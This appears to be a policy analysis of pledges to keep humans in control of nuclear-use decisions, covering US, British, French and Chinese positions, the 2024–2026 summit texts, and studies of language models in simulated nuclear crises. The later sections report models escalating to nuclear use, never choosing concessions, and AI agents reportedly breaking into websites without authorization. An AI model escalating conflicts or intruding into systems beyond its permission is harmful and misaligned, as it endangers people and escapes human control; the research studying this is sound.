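The best-known American appeal to Moscow and Beijing came almost by chance, in reply to a question about cyber attacks. On 2 May 2024, at a briefing for journalists in the Asia-Pacific region, one of them asked Paul Dean, a senior arms control official, whether such attacks were too fast for a rule that a human must always take the final decision in military uses of AI. According to the transcript in the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), Dean was not sure whether the journalist meant nuclear weapons. He replied that only a human being would decide on nuclear use, and that the United States had made this commitment publicly with Britain and France. "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation," he added, and said it would be especially welcome among the five nuclear-weapon states. The Japan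 Times (2024) reported that he had urged both countries to match the pledge.

Dean's version was shorter than the one he was asking them to match because it left out the actions that inform and execute the decision. He may simply have been summarising the working paper for journalists. But the Lima statement, which Washington and Beijing agreed on six months later, also covered only the decision.

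| Text | Steps before the decision | The decision | Steps after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, June 2022 | Not specified | Under political control | Not specified, though control applies "at all times" |
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, July 2022 | Covered if critical | Covered | Covered if critical |
| U.S. Department of Defense, October 2022 | Covered if critical | The president's | Covered if critical |
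| First US declaration, February 2023 | Covered if critical | Covered | Covered if critical |
| Later declaration by the U.S. State Department, November 2023 | No nuclear clause | No nuclear clause | No nuclear clause |
| Paul Dean, May 2024 | Not mentioned | Only a human | Not mentioned |

The shorter promise is easier for a government to accept, because the government doesn't have to disclose anything about its warning systems or give up any software except the kind that launches weapons automatically. But a government would still be fully keeping the promise when the president has seven minutes left to decide and a ranked list of options on her screen.

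Dean was asking at a bad time. In the same briefing he criticised Russia for ceasing to implement New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, and said that Washington needed a partner in Beijing that would negotiate in good faith. Kimball and Giacomo noted that spring, in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, that Russia was refusing arms control talks for as long as the United States supported Ukraine. Since Russia was rejecting talks even on missile numbers, it had little reason to agree to an American request on AI.

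### American law and practice

Congress has put part of the principle into law. In 2023 a group of members proposed a ban on spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but their bill did not pass. Congress later adopted a milder provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the annual law that sets military policy. It states as American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it lists are the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle that executing a president's nuclear order requires positive human action.

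A machine that fired missiles by itself would clearly conflict with this law, but the law barely addresses warning and advice, including a program that persuades a president to fire them. As a statement of policy, it sets no penalty. An earlier authorisation act, for fiscal year 2022, may have more practical value because it ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems for warning and attack assessment. Such a review can find faults that a promise of human control would not prevent.

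US Strategic Command has said publicly that it wants more AI. In October 2024 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told an intelligence conference that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. By March 2026 the head of the command was calling AI "integral" to its mission. Both statements are consistent with a promise that a human decides. The command keeps secret the details needed to judge whether they are also consistent with the promise about informing decisions, such as whether an analyst can look at the original signal and overrule the software before a warning goes up the chain of command.

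The United States therefore still holds, in law and in its commanders' public statements, that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Its commitment to the wider 2022 wording is harder to judge. Donald Trump's administration is not known to have withdrawn that wording, but has shown little interest in building on it. In the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), the former American official Thomas Countryman complains of an "absence of any clear action" from Washington on nuclear risk reduction. When members of Congress asked in March 2026 about direct talks with Russia or China, the State Department's top arms control official said only that the United States planned to work through the P5 process.

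### British and French policy

Britain has kept its 2022 strategy as the basis of its policy. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee recommended that the government lead international efforts to prohibit AI in NC3. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* cited the 2022 strategy as part of the government's overall approach. That strategy protects political control but allows AI in strategic systems, so it falls short of the ban the committee wanted. The government cited the strategy again in a 2025 submission to the United Nations. Britain thus appears to stand by both its own promise of "human political control" and the joint wording.

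A more recent British decision complicates the word "sovereign". Britain plans to buy F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission, in which allied aircraft would carry American bombs. Under NATO's procedures, both the American president and the British prime minister would have to authorise such a mission. This adds a human decision and a second chain of warnings and advice to inform it, but the two leaders would not be independent checks if they received the same flawed assessment.

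French policy has long focused on who may order the use of nuclear weapons. Only the president can, and France stays out of the NATO group that discusses nuclear planning. In a speech at the Île Longue submarine base in March 2026, Emmanuel Macron announced a larger arsenal and closer nuclear cooperation with European partners, but kept the final decision with the French president. This rule is meant mainly to exclude other governments. It also prevents software from making the decision, but barely covers the use of software to inform it. On that point, the 2022 joint paper remains the clearer French commitment, and France is not known to have disowned it.

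All three governments support human control, but in December 2025 they voted against General Assembly resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command.

### Britain and France as intermediaries

Britain and France have some advantages in extending the principle to other states. Both made accident agreements with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. According to Tianjiao Jiang, a Chinese contributor to Dall’Arche, Doyle and colleagues' *European and P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), China already has dialogues on strategic security with both countries. Jiang also thinks that political statements of restraint, whether by one state, two or all five, are the most urgent of the measures the five had put forward for the 2022 conference. A French–Chinese or British–Chinese statement modelled on the Lima one would be a statement of this kind.

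Britain also chaired the P5 process before and during the 2026 review conference. In the same collection, Sahil Shah urged Britain to include technical experts in the delegations, perhaps set up a working group on AI, and work towards common minimum standards that included meaningful human control. Emmanuelle Maitre suggested that France and Britain together propose the risk-reduction measures they thought most important, even though some of the five had ruled out adopting anything new. She reasoned that discussing a measure now might make it easier to adopt later. The five took 36 years to jointly adopt the 1985 sentence on nuclear war, which suggests that she is right but that adoption could take a long time.

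Countryman was less hopeful and thought Britain had not shown the ambition the job needed. Shah is more sympathetic, explaining that Western governments had adopted a "no business as usual" policy towards Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and that London was wary of expanding the agenda or sending more senior officials. But limiting contact with Moscow also makes it harder for Britain to persuade it.

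The larger difficulty is that Moscow and Beijing have reasons to see the three countries as one side. All are NATO members, and Britain's submarines carry American-made missiles. When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, he argued that the British and French arsenals should count alongside the American one. In a statement published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2026), American, British and French experts call for continued solidarity among the three and refer to Russia and China as adversaries. The experts spoke for themselves, but serving officials from the three governments had joined their discussions.

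Chinese objections go beyond membership of the alliance. Jiang argues that China alone among the five opposes extended deterrence, which means protecting allies with one's own nuclear weapons. He sees the growing nuclear cooperation between Britain and France as another example. A Chinese official could therefore agree that humans should decide on nuclear use and still not want to join a group whose members promise to use nuclear weapons on behalf of others.

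The joint paper of 2022 made this worse. Its first paragraph condemns Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression" against Ukraine, so no Russian diplomat could have signed it. It also urges other states to publish more about their nuclear policy and budgets, and to stop producing uranium and plutonium for weapons. In its own review, the Pentagon directed the demand to stop production at China by name. A government that accepted the whole paper to endorse human control would also have had to accept much of Western nuclear policy. But the pledge is a single sentence, which the three countries could offer by itself.

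Russia has reason to want separate promises from Britain and France, even if it regards them as American auxiliaries. The experts in the CSIS statement value "separate centers of decisionmaking" in Washington, London and Paris because they make an adversary less certain how the alliance would respond. But separate centres also mean that three leaders could each order a launch on a false warning, and an American promise would not prevent a British or French mistake.

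## The Seoul and Lima texts of 2024 and US–Chinese talks since

At the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, Pakistan became the first nuclear-armed state outside the NPT to accept the wording that the United States, Britain and France had agreed on two years earlier. China took part in the summit but did not endorse the outcome. Two months later, in Lima, Xi Jinping accepted a shorter version of the principle from Joe Biden.

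### The nuclear clause in Seoul

Most of the Seoul document, the Blueprint for Action, concerns military AI in general. The nuclear clause is in the fifth of its twenty paragraphs, after a passage on the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Readable's *REAIM Blueprint for Action* (2024) reprints the full text. The clause keeps the 2022 phrase about actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, so it covers steps before and after the decision. The drafters added the words "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which probably made it easier for governments that want to abolish nuclear weapons to sign.

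The Seoul commitment was weaker than the earlier one. In 2022 the three governments wrote "we will", but the Seoul endorsers agreed only that it was "especially crucial" to maintain human control, which a government can say whether or not it has nuclear weapons. Press reports made the clause look broader than it was. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) and GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) both dropped the word "critical" and shortened the clause to "all actions" concerning nuclear use. That wording would cover any routine job that contributes to a strike, such as forecasting the weather for a bomber crew.

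South Korea's foreign ministry counted 61 states in support of the Seoul blueprint. According to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), they included the United States, France, Britain and Pakistan, but not the other five nuclear-armed states. China's absence attracted the most attention because it had endorsed a milder "call to action" at the first summit, in The Hague, as Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*.

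Beijing seems not to have explained its refusal in public. It may not have wanted to join a pledge that three NATO members had drafted. It may have disliked the scope, because "informing" covers early warning, which China is still building up and says little about. Or it may have preferred to make the concession to Biden directly and get some credit for it.

Xi's agreement in Lima makes it unlikely that China objected to the principle that humans should decide. It doesn't show whether China objected to the source of the Seoul sentence or to its scope, because the Lima text was both bilateral and narrower. This matters for spreading the principle, since another sponsor could offer China the longer Seoul wording if the problem was the source, but China will probably accept only the shorter Lima wording if the problem was the scope.

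### A Coruña without the clause

The third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, adopted *Pathways to Action*, which does not mention nuclear weapons. *Pathways to Action* does say that it builds on the Blueprint and aims to put the earlier principles into practice. A government could therefore argue that the Seoul clause still stands, but this would be a weak basis for holding anyone to it.

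Some of the new text would still be useful in a missile-warning centre. Under it, decision-support software should support human judgement, "not replace" it, and states should take account of training and fatigue when deciding how far people are involved. They should also consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. A promise about the launch decision does not cover the danger of an officer too tired to question what the screen shows. But human involvement only has to be "appropriate", which lets each state set its own level.

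Support had also fallen. At the summit, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, but the United States and China did not, according to The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. The total had reached 40 three weeks later, when RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, wrote about the summit. By July, Spain's foreign ministry listed 45 states in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), of which only France, Britain and Pakistan have nuclear weapons.

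The REAIM figures suggest that the nuclear clause did not limit support, although the American decision to drop it in 2023 had made it look like an obstacle. The Seoul text, which included the clause, attracted 61 states. The A Coruña text attracted only 45, and the clause cannot have kept governments away because the text did not contain it. The change of administration in Washington probably mattered more. The United States endorsed the Seoul text under Biden but did not endorse the A Coruña text under Donald Trump, and other governments may have seen less point in signing without it. RSIS thought it unclear whether there would be a fourth summit.

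### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024, during a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence does not mention AI, though the sentences before and after it do. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) added the reference to AI. The word "maintain" in the readout implies that both governments already had such control, so neither was announcing a change.

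Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. This matters because a readout is one government's account of a meeting, which the other side does not sign, and because Beijing had left the nuclear language out of its account of the Bali meeting in 2022.

The Chinese and American readouts of the Lima meeting differed mainly in emphasis. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* describes an unusual Chinese readout that attributed remarks to Xi very directly, at one point in the first person, on the future of the relationship. The American readout largely repeated the previous year's, and its one notable addition was human control. Xi also listed Taiwan among four "red lines" and offered to work with the incoming Trump administration. For Beijing, the nuclear sentence was probably a small part of a message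 to the next president.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, briefed reporters afterwards (The White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Asked how imminent the threat was, he said he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was more worried about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in these fields. He had reason to worry, since China had suspended arms control talks that July over American arms sales to Taiwan.

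Sullivan called the sentence a basic principle to build on, but he did not predict further steps and had no assurance that the Trump administration would carry it forward. When another reporter asked whether China's position had changed since Seoul, Sullivan left that to Beijing and said only that the two sides had not had this agreement a year earlier.

Critics can fairly object that the promise in the Lima statement was easy to make, because nobody is about to do what it rules out. The best defence is that the same promise would be much harder to obtain later if faster missiles or better software made an automatic launch system attractive. Neither government has publicly claimed to need such a system, so neither had to give one up.

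The sentence does not define human control, and it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not early warning or decision support. The leaders offered no way to check that either side was keeping its word, and they did not invite the other seven nuclear-armed states to make the same promise. Specialists at the Brookings Institution and Fudan University have since tried to fill some of these gaps.

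Five of the nine nuclear-armed states had accepted at least one of the Seoul and Lima texts, which is consistent with SIPRI's count of just over half by mid-2025. Neither text had been accepted by all five, and only the United States had accepted both.

### China's position and practice

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated the promise in its arms control white paper of November 2025. In July 2024, at a preparatory meeting for the NPT review, it proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states make the same promise to one another. From that standpoint, the Western interest in human control can look like a way to avoid the main issue, because the three Western governments want to prevent machines from starting a nuclear war but reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first.

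A no-first-use policy still requires human control. A government that launches on warning could start a war because of a false alarm while believing that it was firing second. China's new silos and sensors suggest that it is moving towards launch on warning, and its 2015 defence white paper listed early warning and rapid reaction among the nuclear capabilities China wanted to improve. As China comes to rely on warning, its no-first-use pledge will depend increasingly on the warning system and the people who check it.

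China's main document on military AI is a December 2021 position paper written for the United Nations talks on conventional weapons. In it, China asked all countries, especially large ones, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military superiority. It also wanted people to keep control of weapons and be able to halt them at any time. According to the White House readout, the two leaders in Lima called for developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". This is close to the Chinese wording of 2021, so Beijing may well have drafted that part.

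It is less clear how much "human control" rules out in Chinese usage. In a working paper of July 2022, China proposed to call an autonomous weapon unacceptable if it was lethal, ran without any human intervention, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately and went on learning by itself. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, one that a human could stop would be allowed. That amounts to a human "on the loop", whereas the Pentagon promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear use. China's paper covered autonomous weapons generally, and China does not seem to have said which standard its nuclear forces follow. The Central Military Commission guards its authority over those forces closely, so in practice launch orders probably require a human "in the loop".

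There is little public evidence of how China uses AI near its nuclear forces. Saalman's study shows that Chinese academics have argued for AI in early warning, but their articles are evidence of what some experts want, not of what the armed forces have installed. The reported speed of China's satellite warnings implies that much of the processing is automatic. Older rule-based software could do this, and outsiders can't tell whether China uses anything more advanced.

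This secrecy is understandable, because China's arsenal is much smaller than the American one and an adversary that understood China's warning network would know better how to blind it. For the same reason, Beijing would be wary of inspections, and perhaps of any promise about "informing" a decision if that promise invited questions about its sensors. The United States also keeps such details secret, though its larger arsenal gives it less to fear from disclosing them.

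### The channel from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed in California to hold them. They issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. The two governments do not seem to have held a second round before Biden left office, so officials had no regular meeting in which to develop the Lima sentence.

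Trump and Xi revived the channel in 2026. They met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet a fourth time in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On 25 September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (for the American announcement, see the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026).

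ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official versions, which are nearly identical. In both, the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits". The American version schedules the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese version "in November". The American version also calls the subject "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese version keeps the ordinary term, although the White House claimed that the leaders had agreed on the new one, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

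Neither of these passages mentions nuclear weapons or defines an incident. That autumn the most likely incidents were AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online, breaking into systems without authorization. OpenAI's agents had got into several websites, including an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). If an American company's agent got into a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing might mistake it for the start of an attack, and a quick message from Washington could help. The new channel could carry such a message, but the published texts, unlike the 1971 accident agreement, do not oblige either government to send one.

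According to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. That meeting would not replace a working session of officials, though, and by early December neither government appears to have announced such a session.

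### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The two presidents met on 19 November 2026, shortly before a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

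Bessent's formula covers nuclear strikes by implication, since they are major military actions. It also covers conventional operations, which the Lima sentence did not. But it is weaker on human control, because the leaders in Lima spoke of human control over a decision, while Bessent described decisions that a machine makes with a human involved. A junior officer who confirms a program's choice would meet that description. Bessent was speaking on television, and it would be unfair to hold the two governments to his exact words, but the White House seems not to have published its own wording.

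The Chinese account differs. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", a general phrase China has used for years. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese readout also promised more cooperation on AI. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but the evidence for an agreement on military decisions comes from the American side. After Lima, by contrast, both governments reported the same point about nuclear weapons.

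| Text | What humans should keep | Steps before the decision | Nuclear-armed states behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, September 2024 | Control and involvement in nuclear use | Covered if critical | United States, France, Britain, Pakistan |
| Lima, November 2024 | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | United States, China |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Judgement, with software in support; nuclear weapons not mentioned | Decision support covered in general terms | France, Britain, Pakistan |
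| Shenzhen, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Involvement in military decisions | Not mentioned | United States, and China by the American account |

The Trump administration therefore does not appear to have restated the Lima principle, though it has not disowned it either. Nuclear weapons did come up in Shenzhen. The treasury secretary listed them among the subjects of the talks, separately from AI, according to *Bessent*, Frudd's (2026) report for The Epoch Times. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes" without going into detail. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would also have to settle which actions count as major.

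Competition could still interfere with the agreement. Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" in the same interview in which he announced it, and the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the summit. Bessent insisted that the rivalry would not affect the military understanding. The Chinese may find the two harder to separate, since they had brought up American restrictions at the Geneva talks on AI risk and Xi did so again in Lima.

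Trump's attitude to international rules limits what Washington is likely to do with the principle. In Shenzhen he told APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A statement by two presidents about their own nuclear weapons regulates nobody else, so it should be compatible with that view. His administration would be harder to interest in a text for all nine nuclear-armed states, especially one that came out of a multilateral conference. An easier first step would be for the two governments to repeat the 2024 sentence in both readouts of the Miami meeting, since they would have no new wording to negotiate.

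## Experiments on AI and nuclear escalation, 2024–2026

Governments keep the software in their nuclear command systems secret, so outside researchers have studied substitutes. Some had large language models, the programs behind chatbots, play national leaders in invented crises. Others surveyed people about how they would react to a nuclear threat that a machine would carry out. The Lima sentence covers automatic launch, the subject of the surveys, but not AI as an adviser, the main subject of the simulations. The surveys also suggest a reason why a government might not want to sign.

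### Wargames with the models of 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put language models in charge of invented nations. According to a summary by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern, so a human supervisor would have struggled to predict it.

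People also escalate in wargames, so it is useful to compare AI models with human players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised an American president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then had to respond after it misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia crews. In separate runs, three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) simulated teams playing the same game. Players had 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear.

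GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the teams of human experts did. GPT-4 did so for only 10 and GPT-4o for only 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less. All three models were more inclined than the humans to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used the AI weapon for targeting more than the humans did. Later accounts have sometimes simplified these results to say that the models were significantly more aggressive than people, whereas Lamparth and colleagues wrote that they "can be more aggressive".

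When a model simulated a conversation among advisers, the advisers agreed in what the researchers call "farcical harmony". Leaders consult several advisers partly in the hope that one will object, and the models were poor at simulating such objections. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. The models have long been superseded, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

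### What the 95 per cent counts

The most widely reported of these experiments came from King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. There were 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against a copy of itself. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed.

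The models chose from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their starting positions, eleven were non-nuclear pressure or attacks, and ten were nuclear. Payne scored each option, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. A limited nuclear strike on a military target scored 450. The models saw the descriptions but not the scores.

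The paper reports two different results as 95 per cent, each meaning 20 games out of 21. In 95 per cent of games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. In an equal share, at least one side reached 450 or higher, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. Neither result means that the models launched an all-out nuclear war in 95 per cent of games, or that they chose nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of their decisions.

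| Share of its games in which each model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or higher) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or higher) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike (850 or higher) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Even "tactical use" is slightly misleading. A threat to destroy the enemy's cities scored 850, well above a strike on a military target, so a player could pass 450 with a threat alone. Payne mentions three cases of such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If nobody went on to use one in those games, the number with simulated nuclear use could be as low as 17. The accident rule also complicates the count, because nuclear-level choices had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into something more violent. Such accidents produced both of GPT-5.2's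 all-out wars, and Gemini started the only deliberate one.

The game itself partly explains why the models escalated so much. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory, and a large enough gain won outright. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant "total annihilation". In another, they were warned of the regime's destruction and told that all options must be considered. A cautious official might well make worse decisions than usual after such a briefing. Payne replies that all three models got the same material and behaved very differently. This is a fair point about their differences, but it does less to explain why all three escalated so far.

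Two results are harder to dismiss. No model chose any of the eight concessions during the tournament, even when it was losing badly. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with, two of which were the alarming ones just described. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have made it seem unlikely to escalate that far, and real nuclear decisions come with very short deadlines.

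### The same question, asked five times

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, got a much less dramatic result with a larger and simpler test. They wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend an action for a named country. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

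Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

The contrast with Payne's 95 per cent is partly a matter of units, since he counted games and they counted answers. His games ran for 329 turns, which makes about 650 individual choices. He lists 28 choices at 450 or higher that were followed by another turn. Even if both players had made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, so between 4 and 11 per cent of choices reached that level. Small rates also add up over a long crisis. A game had about 31 choices on average, and if each carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use would be

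$$1 - 0.98^{31} \approx 0.47$$

or nearly half. Real choices are not independent, since a model that has just escalated is in a different crisis from one that has not. But the calculation shows why a program that seems safe in single questions might not be safe over a whole confrontation.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and on 24 per cent of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this inconsistency came from the study's design, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. A military system could reduce that randomness, but more consistent advice would not necessarily be better advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended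 nuclear use most often.

The most interesting finding for an understanding meant to cover nine states is that the models' answers varied with the country's name. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats or use made up 31 per cent of the answers when North Korea was making the decision, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States, in otherwise identical situations. This may partly reflect real doctrine, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to call it bias. An American or Indian analyst who asked such a model about Pakistan's next move might still get an exaggerated picture of the danger, though the test did not cover predictions of that kind.

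All the prompts were in English, which few of the nine governments would use for their own planning. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Multiple-choice questions also represent a crisis poorly. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models picked it in 12 of 64 answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions to them.

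### From a chatbot to an adviser

The results of both experiments are relevant to software that summarises a crisis or ranks the possible responses. They don't show how well AI would detect an attack, because the software that recognises a missile's heat signature does a completely different job from a language model. A chatbot playing a president is also not an NC3 system, and none of these researchers proposes letting one launch weapons. But if one of Payne's models had drawn up the list of responses on the president's screen, it might have left out every concession or put them all at the bottom. Of the promises made so far, only the wider 2022 wording might prevent this, and only if somebody with time and authority reviewed the list.

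Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players for comparison, so it is hard to judge how worrying their results are. People also sometimes choose nuclear weapons in wargames. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe an earlier series of wargames in which military officers, officials and academics faced a crisis between nuclear powers. In one scenario, some groups had a cyber weapon that worked against the enemy's nuclear command system, and between 11 and 21 per cent of those groups launched a nuclear attack. These scenarios differed too much from the ones given to the models for a direct comparison.

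Whether officers would follow a machine's bad advice is a harder question. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2024 study by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn among the research on automation bias in national security. Lamparth and colleagues' wargame also offers a little evidence. They told some teams that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, which made no measurable difference to the experts' choices. This is a little disturbing, because accuracy ought to affect how anyone uses a weapon. But with only 48 teams, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect, and teams that distrusted the weapon at any level of accuracy would also have shown no difference.

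The simulations reported here can show that a model gives poor advice, but the danger also depends on how often people catch it. A more direct test would put officers trained for nuclear duties in front of a warning display, give some of them a wrong recommendation and a short deadline, and count how many objected.

### Why a machine's threat might be more believable

A leader may threaten to use nuclear weapons if another nuclear power crosses some line. The threat is hard to believe because both sides know that carrying it out would invite retaliation and perhaps destroy the leader's own country. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver can still swerve. A machine that launches automatically when the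 line is crossed works in the same way, because it launches even though doing so has become irrational.

The machine can help even if the other side doubts that it exists. Let $b$ be the probability that the other side gives to the machine being real and switched on, $m$ the chance that such a machine would fire, and $h$ the chance that the leader would order a strike without it. The risk the other side sees in crossing the line is

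$$q = b\,m + (1-b)\,h$$

In an invented example, a leader acting alone would strike with a probability of 5 per cent, and a machine would fire with a probability of 90 per cent. An opponent who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the machine exists would put the risk at 22 per cent rather than 5. A government may therefore gain from hinting at a system it does not have. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, a later essay by Schwartz and Horowitz argues that uncertainty about whether the system exists might be enough to make an opponent back down.

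The Soviet Union built Perimeter for retaliation, but the steering-wheel argument also works for a state that is trying to take something from another.

### British MPs and an automated Russian threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the argument on the British, who have nuclear weapons and so should be harder to intimidate. They surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament in October 2024. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a member of NATO, in 2030. In one version, Vladimir Putin vaguely warns NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft there. In a second, he explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO does so. In a third, he adds that Russia's AI systems would launch it automatically.

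In the first public survey, people who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than people who read the other explicit threat. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's line (20 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent). The first survey included a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, which the second survey left out. In the second survey, automation still made the threat more believable, but the difference in people's willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

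The results for the MPs, who read the version without that sentence, were weaker still.

| MPs' answers | Vague threat | Explicit threat | Explicit automated threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia uses them by mistake | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

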